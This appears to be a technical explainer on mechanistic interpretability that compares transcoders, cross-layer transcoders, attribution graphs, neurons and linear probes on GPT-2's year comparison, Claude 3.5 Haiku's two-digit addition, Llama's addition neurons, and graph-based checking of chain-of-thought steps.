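Take a source feature $i$ in layer $l$ and a target feature $j$ in a later layer $l'$, both at the same token position. Before the ReLU, the target's activation is $e_j \cdot x + b_j$, where $e_j$ is its encoder vector and $x$ is the residual stream entering the MLP of layer $l'$. If the transcoder is a good enough substitute for the MLP of layer $l$, that MLP's share of $x$ is $\sum_k z_k d_k$, where $d_k$ is the decoder vector of feature $k$, plus a constant. The source feature's contribution to the target is therefore

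$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

The activation $z_i$ depends on the prompt, but the dot product depends only on the weights, so a researcher can compute it without running the model.

For example, let $d_i = (0.5, 1, 0)$ and $e_j = (2, 0.5, -1)$. The dot product is $1 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.5$. If the source has activation 2, it contributes 3 to the target. If everything else contributes 0.5 and the target's offset is −1, the target's activation is 2.5. On a prompt where the source is inactive, the sum is −0.5, so the ReLU sets the target's activation to 0.

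The nonlinearity is now inside the nodes. In the earlier example, a transcoder could learn one feature that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 2)$. The link from $a$ to this feature would have the same weight on every prompt, and only the feature's activation would depend on whether $a + b$ exceeds 2.

The weights alone don't fully describe the link between source and target. A large dot product is irrelevant if the source is never active when the target is. GPT-2 also rescales the residual stream before each MLP by a factor that varies with the prompt, so the weights determine the link only up to scale. Dunefsky and colleagues measure this factor and treat it as a constant.

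The same dot product can connect a feature directly to the vocabulary. Multiplying the token embeddings by a feature's encoder vector gives one score per token, and Dunefsky and colleagues call these scores a de-embedding. For one feature in the first layer, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature seems to respond to Eastern European surnames.

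### Attention, and the search for a graph

Links between token positions go through attention heads. When a head at position $t$ reads from position $s$, it multiplies the vector $x_s$ by a matrix $W_{OV}$, which determines what the head copies, and scales the result by an attention score. The contribution to the target feature is

$$\text{score}(t, s)\,\left(W_{OV}^T e_j\right) \cdot x_s$$

This has the same form as before, with $\text{score}(t,s)\,W_{OV}^T e_j$ in place of the encoder vector, so all the earlier calculations still apply. But Dunefsky and colleagues treat the score as given, so their graphs can show what a head copied from position $s$ but not why it attended to $s$.

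The search builds a graph backwards from a chosen feature:

1. Compute the contribution of every earlier feature at the same position, every attention head at every position it reads from, and the token embedding. Keep the $N$ largest.
2. For each one kept, form a new vector that measures how earlier components affect the target through it. For source feature $i$, this vector is $(d_i \cdot e_j)\,e_i$.
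3. Repeat from each new vector, keeping the $N$ best paths at each length, up to a fixed length.
4. Merge the paths into one graph, adding up the contributions of nodes and edges that occur in several paths and counting each shared stretch once.

In the numerical example, suppose an earlier feature supplies 1.2 of the source's activation of 2. It then contributes $1.5 \times 1.2 = 1.8$ to the target along this path. The search is greedy, so it can discard nodes that each contribute little, even if they matter together. The published pseudocode also keeps the highest values rather than the largest absolute values, which tends to exclude features that suppress the target.

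### How well transcoders imitate the MLPs

This analysis describes the original model only to the extent that the transcoders behave like its MLPs. Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoders with SAEs trained on MLP outputs in GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. They substituted each into the model and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. For a given number of active features, transcoders did as well as SAEs or better in all three models, and their advantage seemed to grow with model size. However, the researchers had tuned the learning rate on transcoders and reused it for the SAEs. By contrast, Shi and colleagues note that transcoders did strictly worse than MLP-output SAEs across six layers of Gemma 2 2B in results published with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs.

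Transcoder features were about as readable as SAE features. In a blind rating of 50 random features of each kind from one layer of Pythia-410M, 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features were rated interpretable. Dunefsky and colleagues also tried to infer what nine GPT-2 features respond to from circuits and weights alone, without seeing the text that activates them. They were right about five, mostly right about two and wrong about two. One of the five was a feature they had correctly judged largely uninterpretable.

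One of these features distinguished two uses of "caught" less sharply when transcoders replaced all earlier MLPs. In the original model, its activation was 20.0 on "He was caught" and 0.8 on "He caught the ball". With the transcoders, the values were 16.5 and 9.0. A circuit traced through these transcoders would therefore miss much of how GPT-2 distinguishes the two uses.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found a more general version of this problem. A transcoder can predict an MLP's outputs well but mispredict how they would change if the input changed, just as a curve can pass close to a set of points with the wrong slope. In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the MLP's slopes and the transcoder's (their Jacobian matrices) was only about 0.3, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Nearly all of this similarity came from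 "neuron features", whose encoder and decoder vectors closely match those of a single MLP neuron. The other features alone reached about 0.05. Most of the features that reappeared when they retrained a transcoder from a different random start were also neuron features.

This counts against weight-based links, since a link through an MLP is a claim about slopes. It also suggests that transcoders partly reproduce the neurons they were meant to replace. But transcoders seem to add something for very specific concepts. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was active on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases and the best neuron in almost none. However, they doubt that the model represents all such features. Their 13 transcoders come from models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and a newer MLP design, so the results may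 not hold for GPT-2.

### The task and the neuron-level circuit

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, had already studied year comparison in GPT-2 small before transcoders were available. Their prompts have the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". GPT-2 splits these years into two tokens, so the next token should be a two-digit number above 32. If $s$ is the last two digits of the start year and $p_y$ is the probability of the two-digit token $y$, the score is

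$$\sum_{y > s} p_y - \sum_{y \le s} p_y$$

It ranges from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 averaged 0.817.

The researchers found the circuit using path patching, which changes what one component receives along a chosen route and leaves other routes unchanged. The replacement prompts had a start year ending in 01, so a component that favours years after $s$ would instead favour years after 01. Attention heads in layers 5 to 9 carry the start year to the final position, where the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 do the comparison (GPT-2's layers are numbered from 0 to 11). The score was 0.727, about 89% of the original, when everything outside this circuit received the 01 prompts, but fell to −0.366 when only the circuit received them.

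The circuit's attention heads raise the logit of the start year itself. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of the years after it, and MLP 11 mainly raises those of the first 50 or so. MLP 8 affects the output mostly through the later MLPs.

No single neuron can do the comparison, because its activation only scales a fixed vector of output weights. Ignoring the final normalisation, its direct contribution to the logit of year $y$ is a product, $a(s)\,w(y)$, where $s$ is the start year. A comparison needs a different cutoff for each start year, which a sum of many such products can provide but a single one cannot. For example, ten neurons could each be active for one decade of start years and raise the logits of all years after that decade. The sum would be roughly right, missing only the later years within the same decade.

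Hanna and colleagues found that each of the ten most important neurons in MLP 10 made some years more likely and others less likely, in a different pattern. Their sum gave an imperfect comparison, and adding more neurons made it sharper. They couldn't tell whether the MLPs compute with a general representation of number or look up memorised years. Like a neuron, a transcoder feature scales one fixed vector, so a transcoder circuit must also divide the comparison among several features.

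### The same circuit with transcoders

Dunefsky and colleagues ran their search on a single prompt and found features in MLP 10 that received their input through attention head 1 in layer 9, which agrees with the earlier work. They then took the MLP 10 features whose activations varied most across 100 start years and followed their links back through that head using only the weights. The strongest links led to first-layer features with two-digit numbers among their top de-embedding tokens. Only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary are two-digit numbers, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence. The three features that varied most each responded to a range of start years and raised the logits of the years that follow.

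To compare transcoder features with neurons in MLP 10, the researchers ranked both by how much they varied across the prompts, kept the top $k$ of each, and set the rest to zero. For $k$ below 24, the features scored better than the same number of neurons. A handful of features recovered most of the model's performance, and it took many more neurons to reach the same level. The full transcoder still performed worse than the original MLP.

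Adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply. Dunefsky and colleagues suggest this might be because the feature raises the logits of all years by similar amounts. That can't fully explain the drop, because they compute probabilities over the year tokens only, and raising every logit equally would leave those probabilities unchanged. The drop must come from differences between the increases, or from the feature's effect on the last layer. They also plotted the transcoder's performance without this feature, but this is weak evidence for the method because they chose the correction after seeing the result.

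The comparison also probably understates how well neurons can do. Variation across prompts is a crude measure of importance, as the 24th feature shows, and the researchers didn't try ranking neurons by their effect on the output. On subject-verb agreement, better attribution helped remove the apparent advantage of SAE features over neurons. Nobody has shown that it would do the same here, but the equal-$k$ result supports the narrower claim that transcoders compactly approximate MLP 10 when a simple ranking selects the units.

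### Goodfire's replication with cross-layer transcoders

In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire repeated the study with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features each help to predict the MLP outputs of their own layer and all later ones. Its CLT for GPT-2 small has 589,824 features, of which 79 are active on average, and a token accuracy of 59%. Such replications have since become easier with *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library for training CLTs. Its CLTs for GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 explain roughly 70–80% of the variance in MLP outputs.

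Goodfire built an attribution graph for one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and took the 16 features with the strongest links to each of the ten most likely next tokens. They then varied the start year and calculated how much each feature directly raised or lowered the model's score for every possible end year.

The graph recovered the general path from the token "11" to features at the final position, mostly in late layers. It also contained features that favour large numbers. One promotes years above about 15 and strongly suppresses those below, and in ordinary text it is active just before the largest number in a sequence, including prices and percentages. Others are much narrower. One is active only for start years from 06 to 14 and promotes end years between about 10 and 30. Another contributes only when the start year is 11. Goodfire describe the narrowest features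 as more like special-case lookups than the neurons in the earlier study were.

The replication didn't recover a clean comparison. The feature with the strongest link to "18" boosts years above 60 almost regardless of the start year, so it would boost 62 even when the start year is 1790. Each feature scales a fixed pattern, so a feature with the same activation for every start year can't contribute to the comparison. Another influential feature boosts small end years when the start year is below 27, which seems the opposite of what the task requires, although it might help keep the war to a plausible length.

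The mess has at least two possible causes. Goodfire chose all the features using one prompt, which could easily have missed features that handle a start year of 90. They also measured only each feature's direct effect on the logits, leaving out its effects through later features. For several features, this measure didn't match the text that activated them most. For instance, the feature that contributes only for 11 is active before small numbers in many other contexts. It's hard to know which is right without ablating the features. The cross-layer links may also be partly an artefact. In two CLTs for other models, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that features relying more on cross-layer links matched the model's neurons less closely, though they call this evidence preliminary.

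### What a probe for the start year would miss

A linear probe for the start year would probably work well at the final position. When Hanna and colleagues plotted the inputs to MLP 8 along their two main directions of variation, the start years appeared in order along a curve. But when they erased all the information about the year that a linear probe could read from the attention heads' output, the score fell only from 0.817 to 0.647. The MLPs may use information about the year that is encoded nonlinearly, or get the year by a route that the erasure didn't block.

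A probe that read the start year perfectly still wouldn't explain how the model compares the years. It wouldn't show that four MLPs make the comparison together by adding up many partial patterns. It also wouldn't reveal Goodfire's feature that makes even end years more likely after odd start years and, in ordinary text, is active on the "and" in "pros and cons". Another of their features makes multiples of 5 more likely. As with the boundary features for agreement, a researcher would have had to think of these properties before probing for them.

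A start-year probe also wouldn't help explain one of GPT-2's systematic mistakes. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the model should choose a number below 32, but it still favours larger ones. A probe for the digits "32", which are now the end year, could be right on both these prompts and ordinary greater-than prompts. Path patching showed that GPT-2 uses the same heads and MLPs for both, so the mistake comes from applying the greater-than circuit where it doesn't belong. Hanna and colleagues couldn't explain why the circuit becomes active on the reversed prompts.

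## Two-digit addition: attribution graphs and the features that compute a sum

Goodfire's method comes from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Two-digit addition is one of the paper's most thorough examples. If both numbers lie between 0 and 99, there are only 10,000 possible addition problems, so a researcher can record what a feature does on every one.

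The experiments used 18L, an 18-layer research model that got 98.6% of these sums right, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024 that got all of them right. Both contain the same families of addition features, but 18L's are less precise, so the published example comes from Haiku. Haiku is Anthropic's lightweight model, but it is much more capable than GPT-2 small or Pythia-70M.

### Cross-layer transcoders

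Unlike the per-layer transcoders of Dunefsky and colleagues, a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) predicts each MLP's output from the features of that layer and all earlier ones. If $z_k$ contains the activations of the features that read the residual stream at layer $k$, the prediction for the MLP in layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat y_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{dec}^{k \to \ell}\, z_k$$

Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty:

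$$\text{loss} = \sum_\ell \lVert \hat y_\ell - y_\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i \tanh\left(c\,\lVert d_i \rVert\, z_i\right)$$

Here $d_i$ is the concatenation of all of feature $i$'s decoder vectors, and $c$ is a constant. The tanh function levels off at 1, so once a feature is strongly active, further activation adds almost nothing to the penalty. This should cause less shrinkage than the L1 penalty, which keeps growing with the activation.

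Using a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) makes graphs shorter. In many models the residual stream grows with depth, so information must be amplified repeatedly or later additions will outweigh it. Per-layer transcoders need a new feature for each round of amplification. For example, on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a path of seven Copenhagen features, while the CLT represented them all with features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it can omit real steps. The per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, an interaction missing from the CLT graph.

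CLTs take a lot of compute to train because each feature needs a separate decoder vector for every later layer. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU for a CLT with 2 million features on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and about 3,800 hours for one with 5 million features on the 9-billion-parameter version.

### From a replacement model to an attribution graph

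Replacing all the MLP outputs with the CLT's predictions gives a replacement model. With 10 million features, the replacement for 18L predicted the same next token as 18L on half of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard, since the researchers kept only tokens that 18L predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Errors also accumulate across layers, because an error in one layer changes the input to the next.

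To study a single prompt, the researchers build a local replacement model. At every layer and position, they add back the error that the CLT makes on that prompt, and they freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values in the original model. The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original. This match is not evidence that the features are right, because the error terms would make even a useless CLT match perfectly.

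Freezing makes the connections between features linear. For two features at the same position, the weight from source to target is the dot product of the target's encoder vector with the sum of the source's decoder vectors for the layers in between. Suppose a source in layer 3 writes to the MLP outputs of layers 3, 4 and 5, and the dot products with the encoder of a target in layer 6 are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, giving a weight of 0.8. If the source has activation 5, the edge in the attribution graph is $5 \times 0.8 = 4$. The frozen attention heads carry further contributions, but the graph again does not explain their weights. The edges into a feature add up to its activation before the threshold.

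The graph also contains nodes for the prompt's tokens, the possible outputs and the CLT's errors. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path traced back from the output ends if it reaches one. On one example prompt, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the tokens when the graph used a CLT, compared with 37% when it used per-layer transcoders.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They replace each edge with its absolute value and divide it by the total entering the same node, which gives a matrix $A$ of direct influences. Adding up paths of every length gives the total influence:

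$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

For example, suppose an output takes 60% of its input from feature X and 40% from feature Y, and another feature, Z, supplies 50% of X's input and 25% of Y's. Z's influence on the output is $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.4$. The default settings keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This leaves roughly 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges.

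Only active features appear in the graph. If the model's answer depends on one feature suppressing another, the graph won't show that suppression unless the researcher already suspects the suppressed feature and adds it by hand.

The pruned graph still contains many features that have nearly the same role. Ameisen and colleagues found that no single feature was active on all twelve of a set of prompts that Haiku completes with "during". They therefore group similar features by hand into "supernodes", such as all the features that respond to a number ending in 6. None of the automatic methods they tried could replace this step. The grouping relies on judgement, although they fixed the groups and labels before testing them.

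The whole procedure often fails to produce a readable account. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used it to study a range of behaviours in Haiku. They estimate that it gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Operand plots

To find out what a feature responds to in two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues ran Haiku on every prompt of the form "calc: a+b=" and recorded the feature's activation on the "=" token. They displayed the results in an operand plot, a 100-by-100 grid with one operand on each axis.

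A feature that responds when one operand is in a certain range produces a straight band across the plot. A feature for "the sum is near 92" produces a diagonal band, because $a + b$ is constant along a diagonal. A feature for "the sum ends in 5" produces parallel diagonal lines ten units apart. A feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", written _6 + _9, produces a regular grid of isolated points.

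Ameisen and colleagues used operand plots to correct several of their own mistakes in labelling features. They had first labelled features by reading passages of text that activated them, and had mistaken a _6 + _9 feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature, since a 5 tends to follow in both cases. On an operand plot, the sum ends in 5 in 1,000 of the 10,000 cells, while _6 + _9 covers at most 200. Most behaviours can't be plotted this way, and the researchers suspect that their labels for those behaviours include many similar mistakes.

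### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

In the graph for "calc: 36+59=", features at the two numbers represent their approximate size, exact value and last digit. This information then follows several routes at once.

To compute 36 + 59, one route estimates the size of the result. A feature for "add something near 57" feeds a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which feeds "the sum is near 92". Another route computes the last digit. A feature for "add a number ending in 9" feeds a feature for _6 + _9, which feeds "the sum ends in 5". A third route has intermediate precision. Later features combine these results into "the sum ends in 95", and the model outputs 95.

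The combination works because the estimate narrows the sum to a small range and the last digit identifies one number within it. The numbers ending in 5 around 92 are 85, 95 and 105, and 95 is the closest. An estimate that differed from the true sum by 4 in either direction would still lead to 95.

The published account of this graph contains no separate step for carrying the 1. When Lindsey and colleagues prompted Haiku to explain how it had got the answer, its output described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. That is the method taught in school, and the model's training text contains many descriptions of it, so Haiku's explanation is poor evidence about its computation.

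Features such as _6 + _9 are called lookup table features, and there is a mathematical reason for them. Suppose a feature takes its input only from features that each depend on one operand. Before the threshold, its activation has the form $g(a) + h(b)$. For any such function,

$$[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]$$

Suppose a feature adds one input from each number and is active when the total exceeds a threshold. The totals for 1+4 and 2+3 use the same four inputs as the totals for 1+3 and 2+4, so both pairs have the same combined total. If the feature is active on both 1+4 and 2+3, it must therefore also be active on 1+3 or 2+4, neither of which equals 5. So no such feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step. A lookup feature only has to detect one combination, such as a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9. If it receives an input of 1 for each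 condition that holds and has a threshold of 1.5, it is active only when both hold. A later feature can then add up all the lookup features whose result ends in 5.

The weights between features suggest that this arrangement isn't specific to 36+59. The researchers selected features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums and computed the weights between them without reference to any prompt. Most of the links made sense given the operand plots. For instance, features that promote numbers ending in 5 received input from features for 6+9 and 7+8. The researchers had to restrict the analysis to features active on addition because many of the largest weights in a CLT connect features that are never active together.

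### Interventions on the two routes

The graph describes the replacement model, so conclusions drawn from it about Haiku need to be tested in Haiku itself. Ameisen and colleagues set each group of features to the negative of its normal value and measured the effect on later groups and on the answer.

Suppressing the last-digit features on either number weakened the features for _6 + _9, "the sum ends in 5" and "the sum ends in 95", but left the one for "the sum is near 92" mostly intact. Suppressing the features for approximate size did the reverse, so the two routes are largely independent.

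The effects on the answer match the account less closely. With the "ends in 6" features suppressed, Haiku confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9+9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should give the last digit of 6+6 and an answer of 92, but Haiku answered 91. The graph correctly predicted which digit would change in each case, but not always its new value.

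These tests are also weaker than they look. While applying the change, the researchers freeze attention and hold the MLP outputs of the affected layers fixed. This repeats the calculation that produced the graph's direct links, so the experiment is almost certain to confirm them. Effects on the model's answer are more informative. The researchers also typically choose the range of layers that gives the largest effect, and setting a feature to zero is often too weak to change the answer.

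In a broader check of 20 prompts on various subjects, the influence that a graph assigned to one feature over another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. When the researchers disturbed the original model and the local replacement model in the same way, the two responded similarly one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8) but diverged over the following layers. These results support treating the graphs as rough maps of a computation, but give less reason to trust long chains of individual features.

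### Addition outside arithmetic prompts

Lindsey and colleagues found the _6 + _9 feature active in passages that don't look like arithmetic. One was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model was about to predict the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. The graph for this prediction contained five of the features from the plain sums, together with features for the journal's founding date. When the researchers replaced _6 + _9 with _9 + _9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the feature contributes the last digit.

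A sum can also be a step in a longer calculation. Haiku correctly completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. The features for 4+5 push the model towards answering 9, but they also activate features that use the 9 in the multiplication. Other features recognise the type of expression and favour multiplying the 9 over giving it as the answer.

The researchers found the journal reference by reading the texts that activated the feature. It is one of the clearest examples of a feature revealing something nobody would have thought to probe for.

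### The same features in Llama's neurons

Anthropic has not released Haiku's weights, so outside researchers can't repeat these experiments. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for building attribution graphs on models with public weights. Much of the later work on addition uses Llama models with 8 billion parameters.

In these models, units like those found in Haiku are visible without a transcoder. Arora and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on all 10,000 sums and looked for neurons whose attribution scores separated one kind of sum from another. They found neurons for the last digit and the tens digit of the result, as in Haiku, and one for whether the result is odd or even. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits in Llama 3 8B. One neuron in layer 15 responds when the second number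 ends in 2, and one in layer 21 responds when the result ends in 6. Addition and subtraction seem to use rather different neurons. For the tens digit in layer 18, the 50 highest-ranked neurons for the two operations overlapped by only 6%.

The argument about $g(a) + h(b)$ doesn't apply directly to these neurons, because Llama's MLPs multiply two linear functions of the input. A single neuron could in principle be positive only when the operands sum to 5. Llama may therefore need fewer lookup steps than Haiku's graph suggests.

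A different description of the same computation uses circles, as in the networks for modular addition. For a period $T$, one can represent a number $n$ by the point

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\; \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right)$$

With $T = 10$, the numbers 4, 14 and 24 share a point, so this circle gives the last digit. With $T = 100$, each number below 100 has its own point and nearby numbers are close together, so the circle gives the approximate size. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) argued that language models add by rotating around several such circles, although its fits were weaker for Llama 3.1 8B than for the other models it examined. Ameisen and colleagues regard this as broadly compatible with their two routes, but note that some of their features, such as one for results beginning with 9, can't be described as a position on a circle.

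### Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to a single MLP. They began with questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and found that the model adds 6 and 8, gets 14, and converts 14 to February. It does not move six steps around a circle, even though earlier work had shown that language models arrange the months in one.

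They located the computation by searching for small subspaces of the residual stream. The search is like training a probe, except that it learns from the effects of patching. For example, it looks for directions that make the model answer "December" when copied from "six months after October" into "two months after April". Just before the layer 18 MLP, patches at the final position controlled the input month and the number of months to add with over 95% accuracy. Just after it, accuracy for the input month had dropped by about 80 points, and patches that controlled the output month now worked every time. Hours, weekdays and plain addition followed the same pattern, so this MLP seems to combine the two inputs.

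Patching between tasks confirmed that the intermediate result is an ordinary number. Copying the relevant subspace from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February" about as reliably as it answers such questions normally. In the other direction, copying from "six months after August" made an addition prompt produce 14, or sometimes 114. Llama usually gets "twenty months after October" wrong. Among the prompts it answered incorrectly, patching recovered the right sum (30 in this example) in 63% of cases, so the mistake in those cases comes from converting the sum to a month.

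Probing only for the expected circle of months would have been misleading. Feucht and colleagues could recover this circle at the position of the input month in every layer. At the final position, they couldn't reliably recover it for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the answer had begun to form. Probes trained only on plain addition, for circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, succeeded at layer 18, even on months, whose natural period is 12. The researchers then used these probes' directions to edit the activations. For example, changing the sum for "four months after March" from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. The edits worked on all the tasks, but only when the researchers scaled the circular components to ten times their normal size.

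The researchers identified 28 neurons in the MLP, about 0.2% of the total, that perform the addition in all of these tasks. The neurons fall into groups by period, and each group computes the sum for its period and writes it to the plane that the probe for that period found.

### What this implies for learned dictionaries

Shabalin and Piotrowski studied how transcoders represent these neurons. They searched three publicly available transcoders for features that write to the subspace where the sum appears. Most were neuron features, which closely match a single neuron, and only these had a strong effect on the answer. Removing their contributions reduced accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. Other features matched the neurons less closely, and the researchers think these are artefacts of training.

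On this task, the transcoders mostly rediscovered units that the model already had. Researchers can find those units without training a transcoder, as Feucht and colleagues did. The pattern extends beyond arithmetic. In the later layers of the models they studied, neuron features accounted for more than half of all feature activations. A larger dictionary didn't help much. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a transcoder with about a million features shared only 22,000 of them with a second transcoder trained from a different random start. That is close to the layer's neuron count, which is 20,480 if positive and negative activations count separately.

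These results conflict with those of Ameisen and colleagues, who found that both kinds of transcoder clearly beat neurons with small activations removed. Shabalin and Piotrowski reproduced that result in Gemma 3 4B, then trained a single linear correction for the output of the remaining neurons. With the correction, the neurons matched the original model's predictions better than transcoders did, even though they reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. Some of the detail transcoders capture therefore seems to have little effect on what the model does.

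There are still reasons to train a dictionary. A neuron feature is typically active about a third of the time its neuron is, so it may isolate one of the neuron's uses. When Gemma translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons with mixed meanings were active, while the transcoder had features specifically for red, each combining two to four neurons. Nobody has established whether Haiku's addition features are also neuron features, since Shabalin and Piotrowski examined only two small cross-layer transcoders, neither from a Claude model. But a claim that a learned dictionary has revealed an arithmetic mechanism now needs a comparison with the neurons of the same MLP, scored with the same attribution method.

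### What probes establish about addition

Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, used linear probes and the logit lens to follow addition through the 32 layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct. The logit lens applies the model's final matrix to the vector at an earlier layer to see which token that vector would favour. Neither technique changes the model's activations.

Probes could distinguish $a+b$, $b+a$ and $a+a$ (with $a > b$) in the early layers, and this carried over to four-digit numbers by layer 14. Probes for the sum improved sharply around layer 16 and were almost perfect from layer 19. Probes for whether each column produces a carry also reached nearly 100% by layer 19. Probes for the individual digits of the result became reliable only after about layer 28, and the logit lens first ranked the correct token highest between layers 23 and 31. Yan interprets this as four stages: recognising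 the structure, computing, representing the result, and producing the output.

The layer at which the sum becomes readable agrees well with the experiments on layer 18 in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. Layer-by-layer probes take little compute and help decide where to look. The order of the later stages is less certain because it depends on how the labels were defined. The sum probes had to distinguish results within narrow ranges, such as 500 to 509, where only the last digit varies. The last digit was therefore readable by layer 19 within one range. The digit probes succeeded at a later layer, but this may only mean that a single set of weights couldn't yet read the digit across all ranges.

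| Question | Evidence from probes | Evidence from circuit experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the sum appear? | It is readable from about layer 19 (Yan) | Patches can control the result just after the MLP of layer 18 (Feucht and colleagues) |
| How does the model form it? | None | Haiku estimates the size and computes the last digit separately (Ameisen and colleagues) |
| Which parts does the answer depend on? | None | Removing neuron features cuts accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6% (Shabalin and Piotrowski) |
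| Do other tasks share the mechanism? | A hundreds-digit probe trained on addition scores over 80% on multiplication and 60–70% on subtraction (Yan) | A patch from "6+8=" makes the model answer "February" (Feucht and colleagues) |
| Does the model carry? | Carries are readable from about layer 19 (Yan) | The account of 36+59 has no carrying step, but nobody tested for one in Llama |

A successful probe can suggest the wrong algorithm. Yan takes the carry probes as a sign that the model processes carries, but a linear probe could also detect carries in a model that never uses them. For example, a model might have only lookup features like _6 + _9, one for each pair of final digits. The digits add up to 10 or more in 45 of the 100 pairs, so a probe that gives those 45 features a positive weight and the rest zero would detect a carry from the units column perfectly. To test whether Llama uses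 the carry, one could shift the activations for 36+53 along the probe's direction to the value for 36+59 and check whether the tens digit of the answer goes up by one.

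## Checking Boolean and arithmetic steps: attribution graphs compared with probes

The attribution graph for 36+59 explains a correct answer. Graphs might also help to detect mistakes, if the computation behind a wrong answer looks different from that behind a right one. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The model solved each problem in a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps written in ordinary text. A classifier using statistics of each step's attribution graph detected wrong steps much better than a linear probe did. However, the probe was weak, and the statistics leave out most of what makes a circuit informative.

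### The steps and their labels

Zhao and colleagues generated two kinds of random expression. Boolean expressions combine True and False using "and", "or" and "not". Arithmetic expressions combine single-digit integers using addition, subtraction and multiplication. Each expression has 3, 5, 7 or 10 operators. There are 10,000 expressions at each of these levels of difficulty, except for Boolean expressions with 3 operators, because fewer than 10,000 exist. They also used GSM8K, a public set of school-level word problems.

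To label the steps, the researchers prompted Llama after each one to give the remaining expression. For example, after the step 3+5=8 in (3+5)\*2, the remaining expression should be 8\*2. A program checked whether it had the same value as the original. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, judged each step separately, and the researchers kept a step only if the two methods agreed. For GSM8K, they used the judge alone. Human annotators labelled about 700 of the Boolean and arithmetic steps, agreeing with each other 87.3% of the time and with the judge 84.1%. Most disagreements were about steps that followed an earlier mistake, so the researchers discarded everything after the first wrong step in a chain.

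This left 126,624 Boolean steps (0.2% of them wrong), 155,434 arithmetic steps (1.2% wrong) and 8,737 GSM8K steps (6.6% wrong). The agreement rule seems to have removed most of Llama's mistakes. Going by its reported accuracy, Llama got the final answer wrong on about 3,900 of the 30,000 Boolean expressions with five or more operators. Nearly all of those chains should contain a first wrong step, but the dataset has only about 250 wrong Boolean steps. For arithmetic, about 1,900 wrong steps remain out of roughly 9,300. The remaining mistakes were clear enough for both methods to catch, so they may not be typical.

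### One graph per step

The researchers trained a transcoder for each of Llama's 32 MLPs. Each transcoder has 131,072 features, of which at most 128 are active at a time. Together the transcoders have about 34 billion weights, more than four times as many as the model. For each step, the researchers built one attribution graph and pruned it to the parts responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output.

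Zhao and colleagues computed each graph at the last token of the step. By then the model has written the step's result, so the graph traces the model's prediction of the next token, such as a line break. The calculation of the result appears in the graph only to the extent that this next token depends on it. The researchers' description of the graph as an "execution trace" of the step is therefore a poor fit.

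They summarised each graph with three families of statistics:

- Global statistics include the number of nodes, the probability of the most likely next token, and the entropy of the output, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible tokens.
- Node statistics include the mean, maximum and spread of the feature activations, the average influence of the nodes, the share of influence from error nodes, and the number of active features in each layer.
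- Topological statistics describe the links. They include the density (the share of possible edges that exist), measures of how much influence passes through a few central nodes, and the length of the shortest path from the prompt to the output.

None of these numbers describes what a feature responds to. The classifier could receive the same numbers for two graphs of the same shape, even if addition features dominated one and multiplication features dominated the other.

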